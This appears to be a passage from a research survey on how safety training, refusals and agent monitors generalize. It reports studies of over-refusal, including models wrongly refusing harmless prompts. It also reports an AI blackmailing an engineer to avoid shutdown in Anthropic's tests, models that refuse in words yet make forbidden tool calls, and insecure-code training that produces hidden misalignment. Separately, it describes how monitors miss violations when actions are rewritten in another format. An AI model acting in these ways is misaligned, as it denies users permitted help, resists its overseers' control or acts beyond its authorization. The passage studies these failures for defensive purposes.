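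Similarly, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a method that trains on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so a low refusal rate on XSTest is weak evidence that the method works on new prompts.

The effect of FakeHarm on safety is unclear. López-Ávila and colleagues write in one place that it lowered the rate of unsafe responses compared with training on refusals alone, and in another that it raised the rate from near zero. A rise is more plausible, since a rate near zero could hardly fall further.

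The wording of the answers mattered as well as the verdicts. When the researchers replaced the answers to general requests with Qwen3-8B's own checked answers, wrongful refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2 to 5.2 percent. The prompts were almost identical and the intended verdict was "answer" in both versions, so a consistent set based only on verdicts would have been nearly the same.

### How close the harmless examples must be

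Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether a large number of ordinary harmless requests could replace matched pairs. They used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which initially refused few requests of any kind. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each harmful training prompt as a harmless version that kept as much of the wording as possible. For example, breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became opening one legally to retrieve documents.

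The model refused 3.6 percent of the harmless twins before training and all of them after training on harmful prompts alone. Giving harmless examples 80 percent of the weight in training lowered the refusal rate only to 71 percent. The researchers then compared two options for the harmless training data, using either about 22,000 general requests or 248 twins.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general requests | With 248 twins |
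|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School math problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Closeness mattered even among the rewritten prompts. When Xue and colleagues trained on versions of the twins that left out one detail, the model refused 55 percent of everyday requests, and when the versions left out several details, it refused 60 percent. The share of harmful requests answered also fell from 8 to about 4 percent with these looser versions, so training on more distant examples made the model more cautious.

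The math result is hard to explain through the consistent set, because each of the 22,000 answered requests rules out "refuse everything". An uncensored Qwen2.5 model refused 30 percent of the math problems after the same kind of training, so the starting model mattered. The refusal counts are also crude, because the researchers got them by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

### Rules that the pairs can't rule out

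Researchers were editing examples until their labels changed before the method was used in safety training. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used sets of similar examples for testing, which inspired the unsafe half of XSTest. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) had already used edited examples for training. One of its tasks was to judge how two sentences are logically related, and the edits changed one sentence to change the correct answer.

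| Training data | Accuracy on original examples | Accuracy on edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited examples | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original examples | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on the mixed set gave better results on edited examples than training on 60 times as many original examples, but worse results on original examples than training on either of the other sets.

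Pairs can also introduce ambiguity. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes what happens when editors change only some of the features that matter, as they may if they follow simple patterns. A feature they never change is the same on both sides of every pair, so the pairs contain no evidence that it matters. Suppose a generator always makes a political request harmless by replacing "advocate" with "explain", and never by removing an instruction to target frightened voters. The pairs would make such targeting look irrelevant.

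A model could also use a shortcut to classify the two pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print as examples. Both benign prompts are questions that begin with "What", and both harmful prompts are commands that begin with "Advocate" or "Write", so the rule "refuse political commands and answer political questions" would classify all four correctly. Two pairs are too few to show how common this pattern is in the full dataset, but if it is common, a model could do well on the test pairs without recognizing manipulation. The test would expose this shortcut if it included a command the model should follow, such as to summarize both sides of a debate, and a question it should refuse, such as which rumor would most frighten elderly voters.

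The published results can't settle this, because the same kind of generator made both the training and test pairs. The researchers also hadn't completed a full check for near-duplicates between the two sets. All the tests used single chat messages, so they didn't cover a model acting as an agent.

WildGuard could also distort the results. It filtered many of the training responses and counted refusals in the tests, so any systematic mistake it made could affect both. The testing software counted unreadable WildGuard verdicts as "no refusal" and didn't record how many there were.

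Several comparisons changed more than one thing at once. For example, the new answers to general requests came from a different model and passed a check that the old ones hadn't. The researchers therefore don't claim to know which change reduced the refusals. Most of the experiments used only Qwen3-8B, and all the reported results concern politics.

The main effect of the pairs is at least larger than the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated three training recipes with a different random seed, the rate of wrongful refusals on benign halves changed by at most 6.5 percentage points. Adding the benign halves had lowered that rate by almost 29 points.

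### Looking for the model's own boundary

The teacher needed only two labels for the 1,000 severity grades because they already knew where the threshold was. López-Ávila and colleagues similarly knew enough about the intended boundary to tell the generator what to put on each side of each pair. Developers who can't describe the intended boundary might instead look for the boundary the model currently follows.

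Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, do this using the model's internal representations. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes toxic prompts and rewrites them as harmless prompts that still sound dangerous. Other models remove any that remain harmful.
2. The method finds the direction in the target model's representations that leads from harmful prompts to harmless ones that models often refuse.
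3. It selects the new prompts that differ from a typical harmful prompt most nearly in this direction.

The selected prompts reveal many mistaken refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 61 percent of the selected English prompts, compared with 6 percent of the pool they came from. The selected prompts were much less useful for training. The table shows refusals of harmless prompts on two tests.

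| Model and test | No extra training | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, researchers' own test | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5, researchers' own test | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

Selected prompts were better than random ones every time, but by at most 1.3 percentage points. The twins in Xue and colleagues' experiment had much larger effects, possibly because the models saw them while learning to refuse, whereas Pan and colleagues tried to correct models that had already learned to refuse.

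Asking a model where its boundary lies is also unreliable. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse 300 requests and paraphrases of them. The models' overall accuracy was 80 to 96 percent, but it was 56 to 79 percent for requests that they refused only some of the time.

Knowing exactly where a model's refusal boundary lies doesn't show where people want it to be. A model trained only on refusals may confidently refuse a plain question about an election. A search near the boundary could miss that question because it lies far from the boundary. In Pan and colleagues' method, other language models decide which of the selected prompts are harmless, so the target model learns those models' boundary.

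### Editing images to change one feature

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) start from the intended boundary instead. They take images that violate a written policy, each with a written reason why it does, such as a visible weapon. GPT-4o turns the reason into an editing instruction, and an image model makes the change. GPT-4o then answers yes-or-no questions about the edited image to check that the unsafe feature is gone and everything else is still there.

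The automatic check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23 percent of the rest by hand. This left 1,510 pairs of one unsafe and one safe image. The researchers only edited unsafe images into safe ones, because an unsafe image usually has one feature to remove, while there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe.

Eight vision-language models received the images together with the policy. All were less accurate on the pairs than on the original dataset, though one by only 0.2 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68.1 to 63.1 percent. When a model made a mistake on a pair, it usually labeled both images safe.

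Helbling and colleagues also used the pairs to train small monitors. They took between 2 and 32 images per class and added safe edits of the unsafe images. Monitors trained with these edits did better on new, unedited images than monitors trained on ordinary, unpaired examples. The paper plots these results but gives no exact figures in the text. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training images. But the test is in one way stronger than the one for political prompts, because the test images didn't come from the editing process used to make the training pairs.

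The method requires a written reason why each image is unsafe. Without it, the editor would have to guess which feature to remove, and the automatic check could not determine whether the edit had removed the right one.

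## Safety training on chat, applied to agents

The tests of political refusals all used single chat messages. Many language models now also work as *agents* that can make *tool calls*, which are structured commands that other software carries out, such as a search of medical records or a bank transfer. Developers often rely on constraints learned from conversations to cover these actions too.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot has learned not to reveal patients' records without permission. The rules "don't write private records in a reply" and "don't look up or reveal private records" fit its training chats equally well, because a chatbot without tools can't look anything up. Once the hospital connects the chatbot to its database, only the second rule forbids it from looking up private records. Tool calls have probability zero in the chats, so by the earlier argument about P and Q, more chats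 can't rule out either rule.

### A content monitor on agents' actions

Llama Guard 3, the monitor whose elections category was too narrow for the political case, classifies text as safe or unsafe by the kind of harmful content it contains. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested the model on two sets of examples from agents.

| Test set | Violations flagged | Acceptable items flagged |
|---|---|---|
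| 60 curated tool calls | 85% | 9% |
| 132 instructions from AgentDojo | 54% | 10% |

AgentDojo is a test environment in which an agent does office tasks while an attacker hides instructions in the data it reads. The 132 items are 97 user requests and 35 attacker goals, so the monitor missed about 16 of the 35 attacker goals. Ray attributes the misses to the fact that categories of harmful content cover only part of what an agent's policy forbids.

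Missing information may also explain some of the errors. The AgentDojo items were instructions without the surrounding messages. An instruction to pay a bill is fine if it comes from the account's owner and a violation if the agent found it hidden in an email. A monitor that sees only the instruction can't distinguish these cases, however well it has learned the rule.

In another experiment, Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and instructions. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorized version it came from a tool's output. Three general-purpose language models then rated how risky each version was. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal ratings in the rest, and one with half a billion gave equal ratings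 in every pair. All three had the information needed to tell the versions apart, so the smaller models most likely failed because they lacked the capability.

### The same action in another format

How an agent writes an action can also affect a monitor's verdict. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used a program to rewrite tool calls from JSON, a common format for structured data, as shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer. The user's request, the earlier messages and the effect of the action stayed the same, so the correct verdict did too. The table shows how often six monitors wrongly flagged acceptable actions from AgentDojo.

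| Monitor | False alarms, JSON | False alarms, shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8% | 29% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 67% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 93% |
| Safiron | 16% | 63% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The first five are specialized monitors for agents, and Gemini is a general-purpose model with instructions to act as a monitor. (ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron were built to judge whole transcripts or plans, so their high starting rates say little about their normal performance.)

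To measure noise, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also added blank space after the action, which should never matter. The added space changed 3.4 percent of TS-Guard's verdicts. The shell format changed far more, so random variation can't explain the result. The monitor caught somewhat more violations in the shell format, but its accuracy averaged over acceptable and unacceptable actions fell from 90 to 83 percent.

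TS-Guard's training actions were in JSON, so it couldn't learn from them whether an unfamiliar format is itself a reason to block. StepGuard also trained on JSON but wasn't affected. It may have helped that StepGuard's training examples included different actions in the same context, much like the matched pairs of political prompts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five specialized monitors are too few to identify which property made the difference.

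Another solution is to convert these shell commands from the unfamiliar format back to JSON before passing them to the monitor. A 40-line program that does this restores the original verdicts. It works because the researchers' conversion from JSON is reversible, but arbitrary code that an agent might write can't be converted back this way.

### Training on several versions of each case

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tried to train a monitor to depend less on format. They took 1,000 labeled cases from public datasets and used a language model to present them in different forms, including a user's prompt, a conversation, a record of an agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They then trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter monitor on these versions. The training rewarded correct labels and also made the monitor's internal representations of the same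 case more similar across forms, while making those of different cases less similar.

The monitor was tested on ATBench, whose agent records use a format that was not in the training data, and on two tests that supply a policy with each case. Scores are F1, with 100 the best possible.

| Monitor | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| UniGuard's starting model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
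| Trained on the new data for correct labels only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

UniGuard's average score is 45 points higher than its starting model's. Training only for correct labels on the new data accounts for 32 of those points, so most of the improvement came from the examples. It did about as well as its starting model on ordinary prompts and replies.

The F1 scores don't show how many false alarms the monitor raises. If half the cases in a test are unsafe, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 67, slightly higher than UniGuard's score on ATBench. The training data also included agent records, so ATBench tests whether the monitor can handle a new kind of record, not whether training on chat alone is enough for it to work on agents. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the monitor can handle new tools or new kinds of harm.

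UniGuard's stated confidence was also closer to its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 8 points, compared with 43 for the starting model. During training, Pham and colleagues compared the monitor's confidence in one version of a case with how well it classified the other versions. A monitor that reports low confidence when format affects its verdict can pass the case to a person.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

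Models that learned to refuse in chat face the same change of setting when they act as agents. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open-weight models that were current in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models tools for fields such as finance, law and education, asked them to misuse those tools, and recorded both what each model wrote and which tools it called.

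Even when the instructions reminded the models to check for authorization, they both refused in writing and made a forbidden tool call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which came after all the tool calls. A model might therefore have looked up the data, recognized the problem and then refused. The lookup would still break the rule, but the model would have recognized the violation too late rather than ignored its own refusal.

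With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, and the other five models did so in 21 to 33 percent. Most of this difference came from how often the models used tools at all. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls 11 to 24 percent of the time.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote two versions of 384 harmful requests, one for chat and one for a model with tools, then counted how often a model that had refused in chat made an unsafe tool call.

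| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Besides making tools available, the second version told the model which ones to use. Command R called a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate doesn't mean that it chose its actions well.

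Adding a safety reminder to the model's instructions greatly reduced unsafe calls for some models. Gemma made unsafe calls for 25 percent of the requests it had refused in chat when its instructions were neutral, and for 3 percent when they included the reminder. Gemma could therefore usually avoid the unsafe calls, but its training had not taught it to do so by default. Qwen's rate fell only from 63 to 39 percent.

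Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In each model, they found a direction in the internal representations that separates harmful chat requests from harmless ones. The signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

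### Changing what the safety training contains

Anthropic found a similar gap in its training of Claude. It had tested models as agents in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by unethical means. In one test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96 percent of runs to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

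Researchers tried several kinds of additional training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
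| Chats in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The first kind of data had little effect even though it closely resembled the tests. A model that leaves a compromising email alone might be following the rule "don't blackmail people" or the rule "ignore everything unrelated to the task". An explanation helps distinguish these rules, just as the inspector learned more from the safety officer's remark about ventilation than from a plain rejection.

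The advice data contained no agents, so safety training on chat can carry over to agents. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's published principles more closely, and without this step the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, while training on situations similar to the tests didn't improve those results.

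The researchers also kept the users' harmful requests the same but varied the setting, adding descriptions of tools that the model didn't need and making the accompanying instructions more varied. When they mixed this data with ordinary chats, misbehavior in the agent tests fell faster during training, though the effect was small. An example of a refusal with tools present removes the rule "refuse only when there are no tools" from the consistent set, which ordinary chats can't do.

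Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. A perfect score is weaker evidence if the training data resembled the test. After training on data that resembled the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. In follow-up work with a wider range of simulated deployments, Anthropic again found concerning behavior in the models it tested.

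Adding good chats to the training data can even hide bad behavior. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful, harmless chats. The model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22 percent when its instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples.

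The good chats rule out "behave badly everywhere" but not "behave badly when the prompt looks like code". In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chats. This nearly removed the bad behavior both with and without the code-like format, although the rate with it, 0.41 percent, was still about ten times the rate without it. Later chat training can therefore reduce bad behavior outside chat, but a standard chat test can't show whether any remains there.

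### What a probe learned instead of harm

One kind of monitor uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal representations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but between 0 and 43 percent accurate on harmful prompts from two other datasets.

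Guessing would be right about half the time, so the worst results can't come from noise alone. The probes must have learned a feature that separated the training datasets but tended to give the wrong answer on the new ones. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also 84 to 100 percent accurate on the original datasets, so the training task didn't require understanding harm.

Wang and colleagues then changed content and phrasing separately. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had it rephrase the harmless versions. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on three language models. The probes should classify all the rewritten prompts as harmless.

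| Language model | Original test | Harmless content, old phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes had largely learned how the harmful prompts in their training data were phrased. They wrongly flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts that kept that phrasing, but far fewer after the phrasing changed. They also reacted to particular words, wrongly flagging 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process.

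More complex classifiers made the same mistakes, and so did probes that used other layers of the language models. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96 percent of the original harmful prompts and nearly all the harmless ones. This suggests that the representations contained information about harm that the probes didn't use. But the models were asked only about the original prompts, so this doesn't show how well they would have classified the rewritten ones.

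In the training data, harmful content and a particular kind of phrasing nearly always occurred together. Harmless prompts with that phrasing would separate the two, and the researchers' rewritten prompts are examples. If a probe trained on some of these prompts classified the rest correctly, that would be strong evidence that ambiguous training data had caused the errors.

### Labeling the cases on which classifiers disagree

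Developers don't always know in advance which features occur together, but training several classifiers on the same data can help them find out. In the 2020 study of underspecification mentioned earlier, D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers were equally accurate at first but behaved differently when conditions changed. For example, classifiers of eye scans diverged on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

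Monitors for agents can diverge in the same way. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also used AgentHarm, a test of harmful and harmless agent tasks. When actions were written in JSON, TS-Guard and StepGuard had almost the same accuracy, 75.2 and 75.4 percent, averaged over acceptable and unacceptable actions. When they were written as shell commands, TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose by 12.6 points and StepGuard's fell by 0.5. Unlike D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chance, because the two monitors also differed in their training data. But it shows that no one could have predicted the difference from the original test scores.

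Classifiers trained separately may still all learn the same wrong rule. Lee, Yao and Finn's method, which would ask for a label on the cow in the desert, therefore trains them to differ. It gives two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, the labeled examples and a collection of unlabeled new inputs x, then minimizes:

errors on the labeled examples + λ · I(f₁(x); f₂(x))

The first part makes both classifiers fit the labels. I is the *mutual information* of their verdicts on the new inputs, which measures how well one classifier's verdict predicts the other's, and λ sets its weight. I is zero when the verdicts are statistically independent and high when the classifiers always agree or always disagree, so the method favors unrelated rules over opposite ones. A classifier could also make I zero by giving every input the same verdict. Another term prevents this by keeping the share of each verdict on the new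 inputs close to its share in the training data.

For the probes, one classifier might learn to detect harm and the other to detect phrasing. Suppose half the new inputs are harmful prompts and half are harmless, and each half is split equally between the old phrasing and new phrasing. The two classifiers then agree on half the prompts, and I is zero. A person labels a few prompts on which they disagree, such as a harmless one with the old phrasing, and the developer keeps the classifier that matches the labels. If the new inputs contained only harmful prompts with the old phrasing and harmless prompts with new phrasing, the classifiers would always agree, so labels could not distinguish them.

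Lee and colleagues didn't test the method on safety monitors, where classifiers can disagree for reasons other than ambiguous training data. The new labels help identify the cause. If one classifier gets nearly all the disputed cases right, the original examples were ambiguous and the new labels have resolved the ambiguity. If neither does better than guessing, the right rule may not be among those the classifiers learned, or the inputs may lack necessary information, such as who gave an instruction. If people label the same case differently, some labels may be mistakes, or the people may disagree about the rule.

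## Written rules extracted from labeled agent runs

Wang and colleagues had to rewrite their test prompts to discover that their probes had learned phrasing instead of harm. If a monitor follows a written rule instead, a person can read the rule to see what it covers. Many agents already come with rules written by experts, such as a ban on commands that delete system files. These rules go out of date as the agents gain new tools, but users keep producing labels when they approve or reject what the agents do. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to revise the rules.

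### Broadening and tightening a rule

The method builds its rules from *predicates*, which are yes-or-no properties of one step in a run, such as "makes a network call". A rule joins predicates with "and" and "not" and fires when a single step meets all its conditions. A run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any step. People label only whole runs, so an unsafe label doesn't show which step was at fault, just as a forbidden path didn't show which cell was off limits.

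Each round has four steps:

1. Test the current rules on all the labeled runs and collect the mistakes.
2. Look for a small combination of predicates that holds in the missed unsafe runs but not in the wrongly flagged safe ones. The method does this with *inductive logic programming*, which learns logical rules from examples.
3. Turn the result into possible edits. After a missed violation, drop a condition or add another rule. After a false alarm, add a condition or an exception.
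4. Test each edited version on all the labeled runs, and keep the best one if it improves on the current rules.

The best version is the one with the highest F1. Ties go to the version with higher precision, then to the one with fewer remaining mistakes, then to the one with fewer rules.

The paper's example has 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs, and one starting rule that flags every network call. In the first round, this rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that run a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. Adding an exception for package managers raises the precision to 0.75. In the second round, the method finds a script that stole credentials and reached the network through a separate process, so the "network call" predicate was false. It adds a second rule, and the result is:

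flag if (network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts an external host)

The rules now catch all ten unsafe runs, but they still raise false alarms. After the first round, they had caught nine violations with a precision of 0.75, so they had also flagged three safe runs, and adding a rule can't clear those flags.

### Other rules that fit the same runs

Ma and colleagues list which predicates held in the missed run and in two false alarms.

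| Run | Network call | Reads credentials | External host | Package manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft, missed | no | yes | yes | no |
| Package script, wrongly flagged | yes | no | no | yes |
| Package script, wrongly flagged | yes | no | no | yes |

Either "reads credentials" or "external host" alone would separate the theft from the other two runs. Both are simpler than the combination the method chose, although the method is supposed to prefer the fewest predicates. A safe run that reads a password to log in to an internal database would rule out the first alternative, and a safe run that fetches a weather forecast from an external host would rule out the second. The other 22 runs may include such cases, but these three don't. When several rule sets do equally well on all the runs, the method returns only one.

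The runs also don't determine how broad the exception should be. None of the ten unsafe runs involved a package manager, so the data are consistent with exempting every package manager, even one that installs malicious software. A security engineer who reads "not package manager" can object to this before an attack reveals the problem. In a small study, ten practitioners rated how easily they could improve each kind of monitor, giving the written rules 4.83 out of 5 and a language-model classifier 2.73.

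### What the vocabulary decides in advance

If two steps have the same values for every predicate, no rule can treat them differently, whatever their labels. Ma and colleagues point out that reading credentials can be harmless and calling an outside service is routine, but doing the first and then the second may be theft. The two predicates in their example hold at different steps, so a rule that requires both at the same step would never fire on the theft that prompted it. The vocabulary would need a predicate that depends on earlier steps, such as "has read credentials earlier in this run", which the method allows but someone has to write.

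The paper suggests treating mistakes that no edit can fix as a sign that a predicate is missing. This can help only in situations that someone has labeled, and a wrong label can produce the same sign.

Adding predicates also increases the number of possible rules, so more labels are needed to tell them apart. The paper uses 16 to 24 predicates in each of two domains. With 20 predicates, a step can have 2^20, or about a million, descriptions, and a rule built from "and", "or" and "not" can pick out any set of them. The paper's 191 runs of code-writing agents contain only about 270 steps, so the experts' starting rules and the preference for short rules determine how nearly all the other descriptions are classified.

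### How well the rules matched the labels

The code data consist of 91 unsafe runs from an existing test and 100 safe runs generated by GPT-5.1-Codex. The researchers asked for safe scripts that resembled the unsafe ones but didn't trigger the security predicates, so those predicates separated the two groups partly by design. Another 100 runs, 52 of them unsafe, came from simulated household robots. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is best.

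| Method | Code | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' original rules | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0.480 | 0.667 |
| Language model shown ten labeled runs | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |

The experts' rules for code raised 31 false alarms and missed one violation, while their rules for robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 violations. AutoSpec reduced the totals to six false alarms and three missed violations.

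These results may include runs that the method learned from, although Ma and colleagues describe them as results on unseen runs. The robot results cover all 52 unsafe runs in that dataset, and both AutoSpec scores are identical to the ones the paper gives for the runs used in learning. In a separate, more convincing test, the method learned from 70 percent of the runs and scored 0.957 on the remaining code runs and 0.842 on the remaining robot runs. The robot score is below the language model's 0.881, though the two scores come from different sets of runs.

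### Keeping broad rules away from disputed cases

A monitor that learns from a few reported mistakes can easily overgeneralize. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by storing two kinds of rules in ordinary language. At the end of each day, a language model turns users' reports into broad rules, such as one that allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. The method also groups similar cases from all the reports so far. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" labels, it writes local rules for each label. For example, mentioning that a friend attended a public lecture may be fine if it was an ordinary talk but not if it was a fringe event. The monitor is given a local rule only when a new case resembles that group.

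A broad rule has to collect evidence before the monitor may use it. Suppose s reports support the rule and c contradict it. The method treats the rule's unknown accuracy as a random quantity with the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c), and uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, that percentile is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

which is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule therefore needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it. If the monitor used the share of supporting reports instead, a rule with one report would look perfect.

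The counting is cruder than the formula because, when the language model writes a new rule, every report from that day with the same label counts as support, even reports about something else.

The researchers simulated 5 or 10 days of use on three tests of privacy and harmful agent behavior. The monitor received corrections only for its own mistakes. In a second condition, the researchers reversed 20 percent of the reported labels at random.

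| Version | F1, correct labels | F1, 20% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor without added rules | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad rules only, from an earlier method | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the evidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

With correct labels, removing the local rules lowered the score to 0.931, so these rules account for most of the gain over broad rules. The threshold mattered mainly when labels were wrong. It protects less well against shared mistakes, such as users misreading a policy in the same way, because five such reports are enough to activate a rule.

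LiSA also can't locate a boundary until the monitor has made mistakes on both sides of it. If the monitor has only been too lax about some topic, all the reports about it will be labeled "refuse", and the resulting broad rule may forbid too much. Users then have to report the wrongful refusals before LiSA can write local rules.

### Full policies and extracted policies

Neither of these experiments compared the extracted rules with a complete written policy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, made this comparison with language models that predict whether an agent's current or later actions will break a rule. The models received one of three texts:

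- the full policy for the task
- constraints extracted from a set of training cases
- general safety advice, in household tasks only

The researchers scored all the predictions against the same underlying rules, so a rule missing from the text still counted.

In the paper's illustration, a full policy on publishing reports might permit only summary figures and require the removal of personal identifiers, while a rule extracted from examples might require only that the agent remove restricted fields before release. A table with one line per customer but no names would satisfy the extracted rule and violate the policy. If nobody tried to publish such a table in the training cases, the examples contain no evidence that publishing it is unacceptable.

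In the household tasks, models often had high overall accuracy but caught few violations, particularly when they were given only extracted constraints or general advice. They also often failed to name a rule the agent had broken. The full policy could help models catch violations and name broken rules, though not for every model and every number of steps ahead, and it didn't always produce the highest accuracy.

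The gap could exist because the training cases never involved some rules, or because the extraction missed rules that the cases did illustrate. Zhao and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations. More varied cases would help with the first problem, while the second needs a better extraction method.

### Teaching principles before examples

Developers who have a written policy can also train a model on it directly. Explanations made Anthropic's examples of good behavior more effective, but the examples with explanations differed in content from the plain ones. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) kept the examples the same and changed only what the model had learned before seeing them.

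They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Under one principle, the Charter, the clerk ignores price and picks among the qualified crews, starting with those that have had the fewest voyages that year. Under the other, Coin, the clerk picks the cheapest crew. The experiment had four stages:

1. Train a model on documents that describe one of the two principles. Researchers call this stage *midtraining*.
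2. Train it to follow instructions.
3. Train it on 8,192 demonstrations in which both principles select the same crew.
4. Test it on cases in which they select different crews.

The version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, that was taught the Charter followed it in 90 percent of the test cases, and the version taught Coin chose the cheapest crew in 92 percent. The demonstrations fitted both principles equally well, so the earlier documents determined which one the model followed.

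The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones where the clerk followed the opposite principle. Charter choices fell from 90 to 13 percent in one model, and Coin choices fell from 92 to 46 percent in the other. The examples partly justify the first drop, since the 164 new ones contradict the Charter while "pick the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192. But if the new examples had been labeling mistakes, the drop would show that a 2 percent error rate can override a principle the model was taught. Talking to the model wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it still described and endorsed the Charter about as often as before.

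Principles also carried over poorly to rules that the demonstrations left out. In another experiment, the demonstrations always followed the Charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. Reading about the Charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent for GLM and from 26 to 37 percent for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples.

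In a similar test with an invented programming language, training on demonstrations made GLM worse at following the rules they left out. Its compliance with those rules fell from 75 percent before training to 50 percent after 1,024 examples. The model may have learned that it needed only the demonstrated rules.

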